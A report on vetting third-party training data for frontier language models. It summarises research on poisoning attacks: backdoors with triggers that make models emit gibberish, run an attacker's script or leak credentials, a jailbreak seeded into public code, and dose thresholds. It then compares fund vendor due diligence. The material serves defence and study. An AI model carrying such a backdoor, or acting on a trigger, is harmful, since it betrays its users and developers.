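# Supply-chain assurance for third-party training data in frontier AI models

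## What outside data goes into a frontier model and how it can be corrupted

A large language model learns by predicting text. Its developer gathers trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), the model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make its predictions slightly more accurate. The model tends to pick up patterns in the text, including ones the developer never noticed. Much of the text comes from outside the company, from sources such as web pages, publishers' archives, hired writers, and other developers' models. Supply-chain assurance for training data means finding out where this material came from, whether the developer is allowed to use it, and whether anyone has tampered with it to change the model's behavior.

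Commercial laboratories publish little about their data, so the clearest account of a large training run comes from an open one. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence describes six models and releases the data behind them. Pre-training comes first and uses most of the computing power; four of the six models trained on 22 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. Mid-training continues on a smaller, more carefully chosen set, about 1.9 trillion tokens for the largest model. Post-training turns the model into an assistant or agent. The largest model attempted tasks in simulated settings, a checking program scored the outcomes, and the training program reinforced the behavior that scored well. The last round of training used worked demonstrations.

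### The four kinds of outside data

Web crawls contain text by more authors than any other kind of outside data. A crawler is a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds, and the best-known public collection belongs to the nonprofit Common Crawl. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains in one month's crawl. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, both list Common Crawl as a source, and both companies also run their own crawlers. Crawled text goes mainly into pre-training. Before it gets there, it passes from the page's writer to the site's owner, the crawl's operator, and often a second group that cleans and repackages it. For example, the K2 Team's web collection draws on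 19 sources, including HPLT, whose makers took its text from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive.

Licensed collections come from someone who claims the right to sell them. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) cites content partners such as Shutterstock, Getty Images and TIME, and marketplaces such as AWS Data Exchange, where the buyer and original producer may never meet. Archives of finished text suit pre-training and mid-training, though neither OpenAI nor Anthropic discloses at which stage it uses them. OpenAI describes all its privately obtained third-party datasets in two sentences, one of which says only that it complied with the law.

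Laboratories also commission data for post-training. Contractors write example questions and answers, rank a model's replies, or build training tasks, each made up of a problem, its files and a scoring program. OpenAI reports that it and its vendors create such data, some of it by having experienced professionals imitate real office work. Anthropic lists prompts and preference data (records of which reply a person liked better) for reinforcement learning. Hausenloy and colleagues name Scale AI, Surge AI and Appen among the specialised vendors. A single example may pass from a freelancer to a reviewer to the vendor's platform before the laboratory receives it.

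Synthetic data, meaning text generated by models, enters at every stage of training. *It's All Training* (PleIAs, 2026) notes that many frontier laboratories now add data made by strong models to their pre-training mix. About 10 trillion of the tokens in the K2-Horizon corpus are synthetic. To make its mathematics data, the K2 Team took about 250 million problems from existing collections and had two models from other developers, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, write solutions. For programming tasks, it gave GPT-OSS snippets of real code from a public collection of 57 million Python files. A synthetic document therefore has at least two origins, the model that wrote it and the human material in the prompt, and an outsider can influence either.

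Training stages are less separate than their names suggest. The K2 Team converted conversations it had made for post-training into plain text and reused them in pre-training. PleIAs combined all the stages into one. A buyer who checks data less strictly because it is meant for only one stage is therefore assuming that colleagues won't later use it in another.

Anthropic also trains on sources that don't fit neatly into these four kinds, including chats that users have allowed it to use and text from physical books it acquired. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the disclosure rules behind both companies' summaries puts user data in its own category. Users are outsiders too and can plant harmful data, but there is no vendor to question about what they submit.

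### What the terms mean, with cinnamon

Suppose a vendor sells a laboratory 40,000 question-and-answer pairs about home cooking. This delivery is a *lot*, the unit the laboratory will accept or reject. One of the vendor's freelancers has slipped in 200 pairs of their own. Each of their questions contains the phrase "on a copper Tuesday", and each answer recommends cinnamon, whatever the dish.

This is *data poisoning*, which means placing content in training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The vendor's reviewer reads a random 400 pairs and will probably see about two of the planted ones, but passes them because a recipe can reasonably include cinnamon. The laboratory removes duplicates, mixes the lot with others and trains the model. Because the phrase "copper Tuesday" strongly predicts the word "cinnamon" in the training data, the model learns the link just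 as it learns that "bon" often precedes "appétit". The model now has a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the *trigger*, is present. It gives a normal omelette recipe when asked for one, but adds cinnamon if the request mentions a copper Tuesday. If it does so in 90 of 100 test questions containing the phrase, the *attack success rate* is 90%. The same mechanism can teach a model to insert a security hole when it writes computer code.

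*Provenance* is the documented origin of a dataset and everyone who has held or changed it since. Here a good record would trace the lot to the vendor, the freelancer and the date. *Integrity* means that nobody has altered the data, or seeded it with harmful content, without the buyer's knowledge. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies the word to the whole AI system, which should be free of secret or unauthorised modifications, but the narrower sense is more useful for a dataset. A lot can lack integrity even if nobody alters it in transit. If the freelancer seeds the files with harmful content before the vendor fingerprints them, the fingerprints will still match on arrival.

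Someone could still tamper with the data in transit. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, notes that different teams typically handle each stage of a model's development, with storage in between. It lists crawlers, cleaning tools and shared storage among the weak points. A compromised software package or anyone with permission to write to the disk could silently change training data.

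Banerjee and Aarne distinguish pre-training data from post-training data by how easily an outsider can reach it. In pre-training, anybody can post poisoned text in public and hope it survives filtering. In post-training, most data is private, and the attacker generally needs insider access. That seems right if "insider" covers many people. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes that developers may deliberately gather post-training data from a large number of human participants. A vendor's freelancers are insiders in this sense, even if they never work in the lab, and so is anyone who breaks into the vendor, as happened at the training-data supplier Mercor.

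### Four faults that need different checks

A dataset can have defects that are almost unrelated to each other, so a buyer who checks for one and finds no sign of it learns little about the others.

The buyer may have no right to use the data. Reading the text will seldom reveal this, because an article looks the same whether or not it was copied with permission. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* describes an investigation by Alex Reisner of *The Atlantic*, who reported in November 2025 that Common Crawl's archives contain millions of paywalled news articles. Common Crawl's website described its material as freely available. Checking for this problem means examining licences, terms and consents.

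Lawful data can still be poor because it is repetitive, wrong, garbled or off-topic. Inspecting the data helps find these faults. When the K2 Team examined the mathematics problems that had produced the longest solutions, it found mostly requests to test or factor large numbers, rather than the hardest problems, as it had expected. These requests made up 4% of the problems but accounted for 70% of the GPT-OSS solutions that exceeded their length limit. The team also found that 73% of the programming tasks GPT-OSS wrote ended with "Good luck!", often with a rocket emoji, and removed the sign-off.

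Test answers in training data are an unusual fault because they make the data look good. Developers measure models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions. If the questions or answers have leaked into the training data, the model's score rises even if its ability does not. A buyer who judges a dataset by whether it improves benchmark results will therefore pay extra for contaminated data. The remedy is to compare the data with the tests beforehand. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports filtering its corpus against evaluation benchmarks, and the K2 Team used only the training portion of each mathematics collection that had a separate test portion.

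Unlike all of these, deliberate corruption has an opponent behind it, who can study the checks and write text that evades them. Banerjee and Aarne describe how, in 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone, put malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text gave users a way to bypass the model's safety guardrails.

Corruption and poor quality are different problems, though people sometimes treat one as an extreme case of the other. The K2 Team left most of its synthetic data unverified. It did not check most of the mathematical solutions against reference answers or run the generated code. It argues that a document containing "2+2=5" has one bad token among thousands of good ones, so discarding the document would do more harm than keeping the error. This is quite persuasive for honest mistakes, which are scattered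 and largely cancel out. But the 200 planted cinnamon recipes all push the model the same way, and the rest of the tokens in them are fine.

Security agencies classify the risks differently. The US National Security Agency and its partners issued guidance in May 2025 that highlights three risks, according to a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird (2025): weaknesses in the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift, in which the data a system receives in use comes to differ from its training data. The three don't include copyright or leaked test answers, so a laboratory that followed only a security checklist could still train on data it had no right to use, or be misled by inflated test scores.

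### Why nobody reads it all

The K2 Team graded 7.75 billion web documents, averaging about 870 tokens each. A person who glanced at each document for ten seconds and worked 2,000 hours a year would need nearly 11,000 years to get through them. There is also little time to check the last data collected before a model's release. OpenAI gives 6 August 2026 as the latest collection date for GPT-6 Astra's data and put the model on the European market on 3 September. Anthropic was still collecting data for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, the month of its release.

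The K2 Team therefore ran three automatic classifiers over every document, put their scores on a common 20-step scale, and used the highest of the three to set the document's quality tier. This rescues good pages that two classifiers misjudge, but it also means that someone planting a page needs a high score from only one classifier. People also looked at random samples, which the team calls one of the most valuable things it did because it exposed many faults in the pipeline. But random sampling is likely to miss rare documents. A backdoor may take as few as 250 documents, and a person who read 100,000 documents drawn at random from 7.75 billion would have about a 0.3% chance of seeing any of those 250.

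Often the buyer can't see far up the chain either. Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that 78% of participants at a workshop had limited or partial visibility of their organisation's AI supply chain. The survey covered only 18 people from 13 organisations, in industries from logistics to defence, so it is weak evidence about frontier laboratories. But the laboratories' public disclosures also lack detail. According to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), most developers that name Common Crawl omit which version they used, and none lists the specific sites it crawled. They may keep better records in private.

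Quantitative funds, which trade on statistical models, face a similar problem. They buy *alternative data*, information that does not come from company accounts or market prices, such as app usage or card spending. A fund that buys a card-spending feed gets millions of rows about shoppers it cannot contact, from a vendor that may have bought the data from someone else. The fund cannot check a row against the actual purchase, but it can question the vendor, read the contracts, look at samples and test the data in a trial. The four faults have close equivalents here. The feed may contain information that the fund cannot lawfully trade on, it may be patchy, or someone may have made the numbers up. The vendor may also have corrected old figures with hindsight, which inflates the results of tests on past prices much as leaked answers inflate a model's scores.

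The comparison with finance fails for backdoors because the motive is different. A dishonest vendor wants payment for data that is worse than it looks, and a fund that relies on the data will tend to find out by losing money. Someone planting a backdoor wants the rest of the data to be good so that the laboratory keeps it, and nothing visibly goes wrong until the trigger appears. Procedures from finance should therefore work best against carelessness, weak rights to the data and ordinary fraud.

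### The order of work

The laboratory first decides how much poisoned data, with how much effect on the model, it is prepared to risk missing. Without that tolerance, later tests have no pass mark, and the laboratory may be tempted to choose one after seeing the results. It then vets the vendor and, after that, checks the rights to the data. It does both before taking delivery because either check can end the purchase at little cost, and because merely holding some data can be a legal problem.

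When a batch of data arrives, the laboratory first records who supplied it and fingerprints the files before anyone cleans or converts them, because a later fingerprint would not reveal changes already made. It then inspects the contents before training, because removing a document's influence from a trained model is harder than deleting the document beforehand. Next, it trains a model on the data and tests that model for behaviour that inspection could not have shown. After these tests, it decides whether to accept the batch, reject it, or accept it with limits on where it may be used.

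## How much poisoned data it takes to change a model

The freelancer in the cooking example planted 200 poisoned pairs among 40,000, or 0.5% of the delivery. It matters a great deal whether the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned pairs or on their share of the data. If an attacker needs a fixed share of the training data, a laboratory that trains on trillions of tokens is fairly safe, because few people could get that much poison into the corpus. But if a fixed number of documents is enough, a bigger corpus gives no protection, and every later check has to find something extremely rare. Most experiments on backdoors point to a fixed number, though there are exceptions, and the pre-training experiments used models far smaller than those laboratories now sell.

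### 250 documents at every size tested

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published what was then the largest experiment on poisoned pre-training, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Half of the models got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard estimate of the most efficient amount. The rest, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, got half or double that, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each set at random positions and ran every combination with three random seeds.

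The planted behaviour was deliberately low-stakes. The model was meant to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly broken. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, and the models still wrote normally without the trigger.

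Those 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% of the set for the largest. The attack worked just as well on the largest model, even though the poisoned share of its training set was more than twenty times smaller.

The larger models had both more clean data and more parameters. Larger models learn more from each example, so dilution may weaken the poison while model size makes up for it. Two sets of tests help separate these effects. The runs with half and double the data changed the amount of clean text but kept the model the same size, and the backdoor still appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents. Further tests used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and a trigger that made it switch from English to German. The team varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success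 again followed the number of poisoned examples the model had seen.

In its account of the work, Anthropic leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. The main experiment also covered only pre-training.

### A backdoor that runs commands

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed both gaps in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. Their target was an agent that operates a computer by typing commands, and the backdoor made it download and run a script from the attacker's server. They pre-trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then post-trained each model on worked examples, human preferences and finally reinforcement learning on command-line tasks, all with clean data,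 so the attacker could tamper only with the web text.

The more effective of the two triggers was an ordinary-looking file path that could appear in a user's own request. With this trigger, the finished agent's attack success rate was 92.7% at 4 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 13.1% at 0.6 billion. These rates are averages over three seeds, and individual runs varied widely, from 24.4% to 83.5% at 1.7 billion parameters. The other trigger, a rare string hidden in text that the agent reads, worked on only 10.5% of prompts even in the largest model.

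This measure of success is generous to the attacker. The team gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if at least one contained the malicious command, because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That is reasonable, but it produces higher numbers than most readers would expect. An agent that misbehaved on 2% of independent attempts would score about 48%. Per attempt, the three rates are 50.9%, 10.9% and 0.7%. The 4-billion-parameter agent therefore runs the attacker's command about half the time when it sees the trigger, which is still very bad.

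Ordinary testing would not have caught the poisoning. On five standard benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% after pre-training, and the clean model averaged 58.3%. After post-training, the poisoned and clean models also had about the same command-line skill, and the poisoned models never produced the malicious command on a standard set of command-line requests without the trigger. The most effective poison contained no chat formatting, so a filter that looked for stray conversation transcripts in web text would have missed it.

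Clean post-training didn't remove the backdoor either. In the 4-billion-parameter agent, its success rate was 92.0% after the first post-training stage and 92.7% after the last. In a smaller test by Souly and colleagues, a short round of further training nearly eliminated the German-switching backdoor in Pythia, but their corrective examples were German questions with English answers, which directly contradict the planted behaviour. A laboratory that doesn't know what an attacker has planted can train against it only by luck or if its normal safety training happens to include similar examples. Some poisoning does weaken without targeted correction. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026), a preference planted through web comments weakened after instruction tuning, more so in larger models.

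### The two studies in the same units

The headline doses, 250 documents and 0.1% of the corpus, are hard to compare directly. Hu and colleagues also tested lower doses and reported document counts for them, which makes a conversion possible. Their 2,500-document run poisoned 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens, which is 500,000 tokens, or about 200 per document. The poisoned documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens.

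| Experiment | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Share of corpus | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 13 billion parameters | 100 | 168,000 | 0.00006% | No working backdoor |
| Same | 250 | 420,000 | 0.00016% | Gibberish after the trigger |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters, file path | 250 | 50,000 | 0.00005% | 0% (one run) |
| Same model size, rare string | 2,500 | 500,000 | 0.0005% | 1.4% (one run) |
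| Same model size, rare string | 50,000 | 10 million | 0.01% | 0.8% (one run) |
| Same model size, rare string | about 500,000 | 100 million | 0.1% | 10.5% (three runs) |
| Same model size, file path | about 500,000 | 100 million | 0.1% | 92.7% (three runs) |

The model in the 2,500-document run received slightly more poisoned tokens than the 13-billion-parameter model that learned to produce gibberish. It ran the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts, or in 0.07% of all attempts. The 92.7% result took about 240 times as many poisoned tokens as the gibberish did. Getting a model to run a specific command after full post-training therefore seems to take much more poison than getting it to produce gibberish. It is hard to say how much more, because the experiments also differ in document length, trigger and measure of success.

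The 1.4% is probably a real effect, since the same tasks gave 0% without the trigger. But it comes from a single run, and a dose twenty times larger gave only 0.8%, so the results at the bottom of this table don't establish a dose-response curve.

The agent experiments don't settle the question of count or percentage either. The main runs used the same corpus and the same poison for all three model sizes, so they can't separate the effect of count from that of percentage. Some extra runs used 50,000 poisoned documents with the rare-string trigger in corpora of different sizes. The success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model on 15 billion tokens, 20.8% for the middle one on 40 billion, and 0.8% for the largest on 100 billion. If only the count mattered, and larger models were more vulnerable, the last figure should have been the highest. However, these are single runs, and at the 0.1% dose,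 success rates for three seeds of the same 4-billion-parameter model ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

### Poisoning during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, matters more for bought data because this is where contractors' work usually goes. It also takes less poisoned data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on question-and-answer pairs to plant the German-switching backdoor. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the backdoor work more than 80% of the time, whether the whole dataset held 1,000 examples, 10,000 or 100,000. They found the same pattern when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger.

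They also fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5 results, with $n$ for the total number of examples and $\beta$ for the number of poisoned ones:

$$\text{ASR} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

The attack success rate (ASR) climbs towards 1 as $\beta$ grows, and $n$ hardly matters. A dataset a hundred times larger needs only about five to ten more poisoned examples for the same success rate, depending on the exact value behind the rounded 0.9. The formula is a poor guide to the absolute number of poisoned examples needed. It predicts 80% success with about 32 in a dataset of 1,000, well below what the actual runs needed.

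The threshold differs in other settings. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) covers attacks on adapters, small sets of extra weights that a developer trains on top of an existing model. The attack became reliable at about 23 poisoned examples for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and at 15 or fewer for one with 7 billion. The threshold was much higher in *SilentCall* (2026), where Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues planted a hidden command that sends a user's credentials to the attacker. Across 161 training runs on an agent with 4 billion parameters, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and it became common from about 1,000.

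Some of this fiftyfold range has nothing to do with the data. When Souly and colleagues changed only the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the model, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success varied between 20 and 90. Chance also matters. In one of the settings Pallakonda and colleagues tried, four runs that differed only in their random seed finished with almost identical training loss, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A single clean test run near the threshold is therefore weak evidence that the next run will be clean.

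Larger models generally seem easier to poison. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 examples. The poisoned sets contained 25 to 100 harmful examples. Larger models learned the harmful behaviour faster, except in the Gemma-2 family, where the trend was probably reversed. Bowen and colleagues call their evidence that larger models learn hidden backdoors faster suggestive but inconclusive.

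### When clean data dilutes the poison

It seems natural that adding good data should weaken bad data, and for general damage to a model it does. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share $\epsilon$ of the pre-training tokens and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. With $P$ for perplexity on clean text, they found

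$$\Delta(\epsilon) = \frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\epsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \approx C\epsilon^{a}$$

where $C$ and $a$ depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. In a smooth, well-behaved model of learning $a$ would be 2, so halving the poisoned share would cut the damage to a quarter. The real runs gave exponents that weren't whole numbers, and most of the paper is about why. For a buyer the simpler point is enough: the damage shrinks as the share does.

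A backdoor is different because it has a trigger. Clean text that doesn't contain the trigger gives the model no reason to unlearn what the trigger means. Adding clean data can even strengthen the backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a model instructed to speak German wrote 5,000 number lists, all addressed to a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 ordinary number lists for other users to the training data, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

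Their explanation is that the name and the task always occur together in the poisoned set, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. From the clean lists, it can learn that the task doesn't. A minimum amount of poison is still necessary, so this is no reason to expect a backdoor from a handful of examples. But a laboratory that trains a test model on a suspect lot alone may find no backdoor, then get one when it mixes the lot with its own clean data.

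Pallakonda and colleagues found that when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agent still learned the hidden command but usually began to run it on ordinary requests too, where someone would notice. When clean examples were at least as numerous, 31 of the 36 backdoored agents stayed quiet on 98% or more of ordinary requests. In practice, the laboratory itself helps hide the backdoor by mixing the lot with all its other data. Their claim that a bigger clean dataset offers no protection is less secure, since they varied the amount of clean data only fourfold.

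The main exception on the other side comes from *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), which varied both the number and the percentage of poisoned examples. The strength of a planted liking for Catholicism depended on the percentage. That experiment had no trigger, which tentatively suggests that clean data weakens poison that affects everything the model says but mostly doesn't weaken poison that acts only when a trigger appears. Nobody has tested this directly, and the agent results above are too noisy to support or refute it.

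### What nobody knows about frontier models

The largest model in either pre-training study had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens. Most of the K2-Horizon models trained on 22 trillion tokens, about 85 times as many. At that scale, the attacker's work depends heavily on whether poisoning takes a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the corpus. One person could write 250 documents in a few weeks, if that number is still enough. But if planting a harmful command takes 0.1% of the corpus, the attacker needs 22 billion tokens, or about 110 million documents of the length that Hu and colleagues used.

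They expect production models to be at least as vulnerable as their own, because the attack's success rose with model size and showed no sign of levelling off. This extrapolates from three models, the largest less than seven times the size of the smallest, to models that are orders of magnitude larger. They also note that many developers now add a mid-training stage, whose effect on backdoors is unknown. Their attack always used one fixed command. A backdoor that inserts a different, subtle flaw into each program it edits would be more worrying, but nobody knows whether an attacker can plant one that lasts as well.

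### Setting the tolerance

The experiments don't settle whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or their percentage of the corpus, but setting the tolerance as a percentage is riskier. If the laboratory limits the number and percentage turns out to matter, it wastes effort on filtering. The opposite mistake may lead it to accept a backdoor. A limit of 0.001% in a 22-trillion-token corpus, for example, would let through 220 million poisoned tokens, more than the agent attack used.

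For pre-training, a reasonable limit is fewer than 100 poisoned documents and fewer than about 170,000 poisoned tokens, the amount that failed to produce even gibberish. The limit includes tokens because, as Anthropic points out, an attacker who can get one page into the data can make that page longer. For fine-tuning, the lowest thresholds suggest a limit of about ten examples. Both limits are judgement calls based on a few behaviours in fairly small models, and a simpler behaviour or a larger model might need less poisoned data.

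The limit applies to the whole training run. An attacker who works for five vendors could put 50 poisoned documents in each of five lots. Every lot would pass a limit of 100, but the model would train on 250. Documents from unrelated attackers with different triggers don't add up this way, so the laboratory can set separate limits for separate sources if it has good reason to think that nobody controls more than one.

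A filter must catch a large share of poisoned documents to meet these limits. If an attacker plants $N$ documents and the filter catches a fraction $r$, then $N(1-r)$ get through. To let through fewer than 100 of 250 planted documents, the filter must catch more than 60% of them. It must catch more than 96% of 2,500 and more than 99.8% of 50,000. The attacker chooses $N$, so the laboratory also needs to cap how much it takes from any source it can't vouch for. Reading samples helps little when so few documents are poisoned. In the cooking lot, a reviewer would have to read about 10,400 pairs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of ten planted pairs.

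The laboratory should also decide how often a triggered backdoor may fire before it rejects the data, and this depends on what the model will be used for. Occasional gibberish from a chatbot is embarrassing, but for an agent with access to a company's servers, even the rate in the 2,500-document run (one malicious command in about 1,400 triggered attempts) is probably too high. A tester who knew the trigger would need about 4,300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the backdoor fire at that rate.

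## How quantitative funds vet a data vendor

A laboratory that can tolerate only about ten poisoned examples won't find them by reading samples, so it has to rely partly on what it knows about the people who made the data. Quantitative funds have bought data from outside vendors for years and have standard paperwork for vetting them. But they developed it mainly to find out whether trading on the data could get them into legal trouble and whether the data predicts anything.

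The *Standardised Trial Data License Agreement Template* (2019), a model contract from the Standards Board for Alternative Investments (SBAI), lists four steps. The fund screens the datasets on offer, investigates the vendor, tries out the data and then arranges regular delivery. Many of the forms for these steps come from the Alternative Data Council, a set of working groups within FISD, a trade association for the financial information industry. The council started in January 2019, and its forms are voluntary, according to FISD's *Alternative Data Council*.

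At first contact, the vendor sends the fund a tear sheet, a short standard description that makes datasets easier to compare. WatersTechnology reported that the tear sheet would cover how the vendor calculates its figures and how it deals with look-ahead bias, the use of information that nobody had at the time being analyzed. If the fund is still interested, it sends the vendor a due diligence questionnaire.

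### The questionnaire

The 2024 version of FISD's *Data Provider Due Diligence Questionnaire* opens with a list of data that funds don't want. These include confidential or personal information, anything obtained by deception or breach of duty, and material non-public information, which means undisclosed information that could affect a reasonable investor's decision to trade.

The vendor then provides a description of the data, a dictionary that explains each field, and a human-readable sample of fewer than 100 rows. The rows must be more than three months old. *Key Considerations for Alternative Data and AI Vendors to Investment Firms*, by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, notes that older data is less likely to contain inside information, which is presumably the reason for this rule. A vendor that buys data from someone else also supplies the parts of its purchase contracts that show its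 right to resell the data or build products from it. If the data comes from people or their phones, the vendor includes the terms those people agreed to. It may black out confidential passages. The contracts are better evidence than the vendor's written answers because the fund can check a contract by calling the supplier it names.

Most of the questions are about where the data came from. The vendor ticks its collection methods on a list that includes web scraping, apps, other aggregators, satellites and surveys. It names the providers of the underlying information and explains how it checked their right to provide it. It also reports whether, in the last five years, it has received a cease and desist order, a legal claim or a subpoena, or faced an official investigation. It must answer the same question about its suppliers, as far as it knows.

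At least two people at the vendor have to review the answers, and the form records their names and jobs. If the vendor has a legal or compliance department, one of the reviewers must work there. This makes it harder for a salesperson to fill in the form alone.

Four appendices apply only to some vendors. In one, vendors that scrape websites explain whether they read the sites' terms, respect robots.txt (a file listing what crawlers should avoid) and hide their identity. In another, vendors that handle personal data describe notice, consent and anonymisation. A third covers phone and browsing data. In the fourth, vendors that use generative AI name the tools, describe what their staff put into them, state whether anyone reviews the output, and explain where the tools' training data came from. A laboratory that buys synthetic data could use this appendix almost unchanged.

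None of the questions covers deliberate tampering. The vendor discloses where it stores the data but not who can change it, and it is not asked whether anyone has ever broken in.

### Checking the people behind the data

When people write training data to order, the customer also needs to know whether the writers are who they claim to be. Expert networks raise the same problem. They pay people who know an industry, such as former supermarket buyers, to talk to investors or answer surveys, and many also sell transcripts. Vendors of expert-written training data similarly recruit professionals whom the customer may never meet and sell their knowledge.

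FISD's *Expert Network Research Provider Due Diligence Questionnaire* (May 2026) deals at length with false claims about identity, job history and credentials. An expert network filling it in explains how it looks for such claims before, during and after a call, and how it would test a specific one, such as a person's claim to use a product. It also states what share of applicants it rejects and the usual reasons, how often it rechecks the people it accepts, and when it removes them. A network that recruits survey respondents through another firm has to explain how it vets them.

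This form covers security in more detail than the 2024 form. The network discloses any breaches from the past five years, whether it hires people to try to break into its systems, and whether clients can audit its compliance records. One question covers the provenance and integrity of AI training data, and another covers protection against malicious attacks. These two questions are the closest either form comes to addressing data poisoning, but they concern the AI tools the network uses, not the transcripts it sells. Someone at the network signs a statement that the answers are true and that the customer will rely on them.

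Expert networks also arrange "blinded" calls, in which the expert doesn't learn who the client is, and laboratories might copy this practice. A freelancer who doesn't know which laboratory will receive their work can't easily target that laboratory's model, although poison meant for any buyer would still work. In a "double-blind" call, the client doesn't know who the expert is either. That would be a bad idea for training data, because the laboratory couldn't tell whether the same person was writing for two of its vendors.

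### The trial

The fund asks for a trial because data with good paperwork may still not be useful. Under SBAI's template, the vendor provides the data free for 90 days. The trial data covers the full history except the latest three months, with timestamps where possible. The vendor also promises that the data is accurate and complete to the best of its knowledge.

The fund's researchers then run a backtest. They apply a trading rule to past data, day by day, and work out what it would have earned. They often sum up the result as a Sharpe ratio:

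$$S = \frac{\bar{r} - r_f}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the average yearly return, $r_f$ is the return on a safe investment such as government bills, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the returns, a measure of how much they vary. If bills pay 4%, a strategy that returns 12% with a standard deviation of 8% has a Sharpe ratio of 1.

Look-ahead bias can give worthless data an excellent Sharpe ratio. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *When Alpha Disappears* by running backtests on large US and Chinese companies, changing one rule at a time. In the correct version, a model ranked the shares after the market closed and bought the top tenth the next morning. A simple ridge regression model had a Sharpe ratio of 0.68 on the US shares. The ratio rose by 19.43 when the model's inputs included averages that reached a few days into the future, and by 21.65 when the model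 instead used the whole day's prices but bought at that morning's opening price.

No experienced researcher would believe a Sharpe ratio of 20, but errors that inflate the ratio less are more dangerous because the results look plausible. Zhang and colleagues tested three other mistakes, which never raised the ratio by more than half a point and usually had almost no effect. But one of them, buying at the same closing price the model had used to make its decision, raised the ratio from 0.93 to 1.41 in one Chinese test, which could easily persuade a fund to buy the data.

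The data can also introduce look-ahead bias, even when the researcher's code is correct. Every figure has a period it describes and a date it was reported, as *Reclassified to Conform* (2026) explains for company accounts. Suppose a vendor reports in April that shoppers spent $50 million at a grocery chain in March, then finds a missing file in June and corrects the figure to $56 million. A backtest that uses the $56 million figure for an April trade is using information that wasn't available until June. Point-in-time data keeps both figures with the dates they were reported, so the researcher can see what the vendor was reporting on any given day.

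A correction to past data can make the data more accurate but a backtest less reliable. *Dissecting the explanatory power of ESG features on equity returns* (2022) describes this problem in Refinitiv's environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores for companies. Refinitiv can update a score for up to five years, which helps explain past returns but misleads anyone testing whether the scores could have predicted them.

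Vendors have changed many historical records. *Rewriting History* (Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston, 2009) compared seven downloads, made between 2000 and 2007, of a widely used database of analysts' share recommendations. Between 1.6% and 21.7% of the matching records differed from one download to the next. Some recommendations had changed, some records had appeared or vanished, and some had lost the analyst's name. The changes clustered by factors such as the analyst's reputation and the boldness of the recommendation, and they altered the results of backtests.

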